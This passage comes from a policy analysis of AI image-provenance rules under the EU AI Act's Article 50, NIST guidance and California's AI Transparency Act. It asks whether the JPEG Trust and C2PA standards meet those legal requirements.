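According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed the Code by 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers, 219 signed the section for deployers, and 56, including Getty Images and Lufthansa, signed both. The providers include Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models. Adobe, Midjourney and Stability AI, which all offer well-known image generators, are not on the list. Signing is voluntary, but Article 50 still applies to them if they offer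 their generators in the EU.

The largest signatories have invested in C2PA. Massin wrote in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026) that Google combines C2PA metadata with its own watermark, SynthID, and is working with other companies, including Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI. If enough of them adopt the same watermark, a shared detector could satisfy much of the February requirement without an ISO standard. When Meta signed, it also pointed to its work in C2PA but warned that a growing array of labels could overwhelm people, PPC Land reported.

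Signatures do not show how many images are now marked. The best-known baseline is *Missing the Mark* (2025), in which Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image-generation systems. Only 38 per cent marked their output adequately in machine-readable form, and a smaller share visibly labelled deep fakes. The survey preceded the legal duty, so those systems were not breaching Article 50. There appears to be no comparable audit since August 2026, and one carried out before 2 December would have included many older systems still within their grace period.

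## US policy on provenance standards, from the 2023 executive order to California law

The United States appears to have no federal equivalent of Article 50. A 2023 executive order directed federal agencies to work on marks and labels, but it put no duties on image generators, and a new administration revoked it before the work was finished. The binding rules that matter most for JPEG Trust come from California. They will require large platforms to read the marks in uploaded pictures and tell users what they found, which Article 50 does not.

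### What the executive order asked for

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.5 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on standards and tools for tracking provenance and for labelling and detecting "synthetic content", which includes AI images. The department then had 180 days to develop guidance. After that, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the President, had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate the content they publish. The council that writes the government's purchasing rules was to consider amending them accordingly.

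The latest possible dates under the 2023 executive order were 26 June 2024 for the report, 23 December 2024 for the guidance and 21 June 2025 for the instructions to agencies on marking the government's own images. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the last of these deadlines.

The main surviving product of the order is a report by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical guidance. NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content* records that the agency released a draft on 29 April 2024 as part of its work on the Commerce report. The final version followed on 20 November, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report*. It is still available, but the order's requirement to update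 the guidance periodically no longer applies.

Federal attention has since moved towards fake evidence in court. Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan* lists combating synthetic media in the legal system among the aims of the Trump administration's 2025 plan. The plan suggests that NIST turn Guardians of Forensic Evidence, an existing programme that evaluates deepfake detectors, into a formal guideline. A guideline could help judges assess suspicious photographs, but it would not give image generators a standard for marking their output.

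### NIST's technical overview

NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) describes methods and is not binding. It separates "provenance data tracking", which covers watermarks and metadata, from "synthetic content detection", which involves finding either those marks or traces that AI leaves in the content itself. JPEG Trust belongs mainly to the first category.

NIST concludes that no technique is a complete solution, that researchers have not fully examined how well many of them work, and that most may be years away from widespread use on phones. A valid record can create false trust, for example when someone presents a genuine picture out of context. NIST suggests combining a robust watermark with signed metadata, as the EU's Code now requires. A generator could also store its past output and compare new pictures with it, but NIST found little research on how well this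 works.

The report divides the life of synthetic content into creation, publication and consumption, and most of the measures it covers apply to creation and consumption. But metadata is often lost at publication, when a website processes the upload, and California later made rules for that stage.

NIST favours standards work by international bodies because it can promote adoption and interoperability. This supports having an ISO standard, but not JPEG Trust in particular. An appendix lists current standards, but NIST states that mentioning a product or organisation does not imply a recommendation by any US government agency. Being listed there would therefore not give JPEG Trust or C2PA any legal status.

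The JPEG Committee seems to have taken no part in the consultation on the draft. NIST lists comments from C2PA, Adobe and the photo-authentication company Truepic, but none from the committee, although one entry has no name. When the committee announced in February 2024 that Part 1 had become a Draft International Standard, it attributed the rapid schedule to the spread of fake media, especially from generative AI, and did not mention US policy (JPEG, 2024).

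### California's duties

The California AI Transparency Act began as a 2024 law, SB 942. A second law, AB 853, postponed the act's start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms and camera makers. The state amended the act again on 30 September 2026, through SB 1000 and AB 2713, so descriptions from August are out of date. For example, TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* correctly reported a threshold of one million monthly users for AI providers and a duty to offer users a visible label, but SB 1000 removed both.

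The table takes the current provider rules from SB 1000, in the legislative database of the news organisation CalMatters (2026), and the platform rules from AB 2713, also published by CalMatters (2026). The rules for cameras and model-hosting sites come from CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025).

| Who | Threshold | Start | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI providers | Any generative AI system publicly accessible in California | 2 August 2026; smaller providers from 30 September | Mark images, video and audio; offer a free tool for checking marks |
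| Large online platforms | More than 2 million unique monthly users | 1 January 2027 | Detect marks, display the result, allow inspection, not knowingly remove marks |
| Sites offering AI models for download | No user threshold | 1 January 2027 | Not knowingly offer a system that fails to mark its output |
| Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Devices first produced for sale in California from 2028 | 1 January 2028 | Offer users a mark and embed it by default |

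Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a single breach that lasts 30 days costs $150,000. The state's Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels can sue. These penalties are small for a large company compared with the EU's maximum fines, but they could hurt the small developers that SB 1000 brought under the act.

The provider's mark, which the act calls a "latent disclosure", must include the names of the provider and the system, version information, the time, a unique identifier and whether AI created or altered the content. A JPEG Trust record can hold these facts, but California requires the tool's name, while a trust declaration makes it optional.

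The mark must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as is technically feasible. Signed metadata alone doesn't fit that description, since a screenshot doesn't preserve it. Unlike the EU's Code, California law does not prescribe two layers, but a provider would be wise to add a watermark. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of SB 1000 for legislators, claims that common screenshot tools remove watermarks fairly easily. This is too sweeping, because developers can design watermarks to survive screenshots. Its more serious warning is that a generator can return a genuine photograph unchanged except for an AI watermark, which someone can then use to discredit the photograph.

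California exempts minor modifications by AI, such as brightness changes, resizing and cropping. Software can apply this list more easily than the EU's test, which depends on whether an edit changed the image's meaning, and JPEG Trust's record of actions suits the list well. But every crop counts as minor, even one that removes the most important person from a news picture.

SB 1000 dropped the visible label because, according to its sponsor, Senator Josh Becker, labels can make people assume that everything unlabelled is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which welcomed much of the bill, objected that visible labels are the most accessible way for consumers to learn where content came from. From January, however, large platforms will have to display what the marks contain, so the act will still result in labels on the sites where they are likely to reach most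 people.

### Whether an ISO standard is enough

Platforms have to act only on provenance data that complies with, or is interoperable with, "widely adopted specifications issued by an established standards-setting body". ISO is an established standards-setting body on any ordinary reading, so an ISO standard meets that part of the test. The specification must also be widely adopted, and the act sets no figure for that.

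JPEG Trust would probably fail on its own today, because practical use of it is only beginning. A standard can be published without being adopted, as the Consumer Technology Association's opposition to AB 853 illustrates. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), the association cites its own published standard, ANSI/CTA-2125, as a foundation for labelling AI media, but says that standards need time and industry convergence.

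C2PA's specification is much more widely used, but someone could dispute whether an industry group is an "established standards-setting body". The act does not name C2PA, but the Senate Judiciary Committee describes it as a developer of technical standards and quotes Consumer Reports, a consumer group, which expected AB 853 to speed up adoption of standards such as C2PA's. A court that considered legislators' intent would probably accept C2PA. If it did not, publication of C2PA's specification as ISO 22144 would remove most of the doubt.

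JPEG Trust could qualify under the phrase "interoperable with" because its records use C2PA's manifests and signatures. A file that ordinary C2PA software can read should pass, since it is interoperable with a widely adopted specification. JPEG Trust would then qualify through its use of C2PA rather than its status as an ISO standard.

This argument is weakest for the trust declaration, the type of manifest that C2PA lacks. If a generator records the AI origin only there, a platform could argue that it has no duty to act because standard software cannot read the declaration. A provider can avoid this by putting the statement in a normal C2PA manifest. Camera makers have even more reason to use one, because AB 853's wording for them refers to marks "compliant with" widely adopted specifications and does not mention interoperability.

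The test for the AI provider's own mark is slightly looser. The mark must comply or be interoperable with "widely recognized industry standards", and the rule does not mention a standards body. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes Becker's reason for adding an interoperability requirement: without one, providers could adopt marks that platforms have no duty to read, and users would never see the information.

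### The flood picture on a large platform

Suppose that on 15 January 2027 someone uploads the AI-generated flood picture to a social network with 5 million monthly users, and the file contains a JPEG Trust record that C2PA software can read. The network has to detect the record and show clearly that AI generated the picture, which system made it and whether it has a digital signature. It must also let users inspect the details on the site or through a link or download. The network does not have to use a JPEG Trust profile or show an overall score.

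Different rules apply to a name and rights statement added by a designer. Platforms do not have to display personal information, and the provider's free checking tool may show it only with the designer's express consent, after a warning that nobody can retract it from copies already in circulation. The credits that JPEG Trust's second edition allows therefore need more care than the AI-origin code.

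The network will probably also compress the picture, and the hash in the record will then no longer match it. The network must not knowingly remove the record, as far as is technically feasible, but the act is unclear on whether keeping a record with a mismatched hash is enough. The network could record the compression in a new signed manifest, but the act does not expressly require this.

If a user uploads a screenshot of an image, the provenance record is lost, but a watermark may still lead to a copy of the record in an online repository. AB 2713 extended the platform's duty from data "embedded into or attached to" content to data "otherwise associated with" it, which could cover such a copy. The platform would still need a duty to read the watermark. JPEG Trust's watermarking part is only a draft, so for now a platform could reasonably argue that no widely adopted specification covers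 that watermark.

The Californian and EU rules are closer on what AI providers must do. Senator Josh Becker's press release *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) reports that the experts who chaired the EU Code's working group on marking say California's law helped them define their rules and that the two sets are aligned. Their description is fair for the rules on marking and detection, but not for those on platforms. The press release dates the law's start one day earlier than the statute does.

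### Federal purchasing and the threat of pre-emption

A federal agency could still give JPEG Trust a role by buying software that uses it. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. OMB Circular A-119 applies this policy to purchasing and regulation. Under the circular, such bodies should have an open and balanced process, fair procedures, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus.

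ISO fits that description well, so an agency buying software to authenticate its photographs would have good reason to consider JPEG Trust before writing its own specification. But the policy does not require the agency to choose JPEG Trust over another suitable standard, and ISO 22144 would be an obvious alternative. Suppliers would have to follow either one only if the contract required it.

Senators introduced the COPIED Act in 2024 and again in 2025. The bill would have NIST help develop provenance and watermarking standards and would prohibit tampering with provenance information in certain cases. It does not appear to have become law, and Becker still complained of "the absence of federal leadership" in August 2026. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

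Federal politicians have also tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on enforcing them from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might violate the constitutional right to free speech by forcing AI companies to disclose information. A law requiring AI-generated content to be marked could conceivably be a target, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and no federal law appears to have displaced California's.

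The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that legal proceedings have blocked two of California's 2024 laws on election deepfakes. One required platforms to remove or disclose certain content before elections, and the other prohibited distributing some deceptive election material. Companies therefore have some reason to watch for a challenge to the AI Transparency Act, but it should be easier to defend because it requires factual information about a file's origin and does not ban any picture. A platform that delays preparing in the hope of federal pre-emption risks daily penalties from 1 January.
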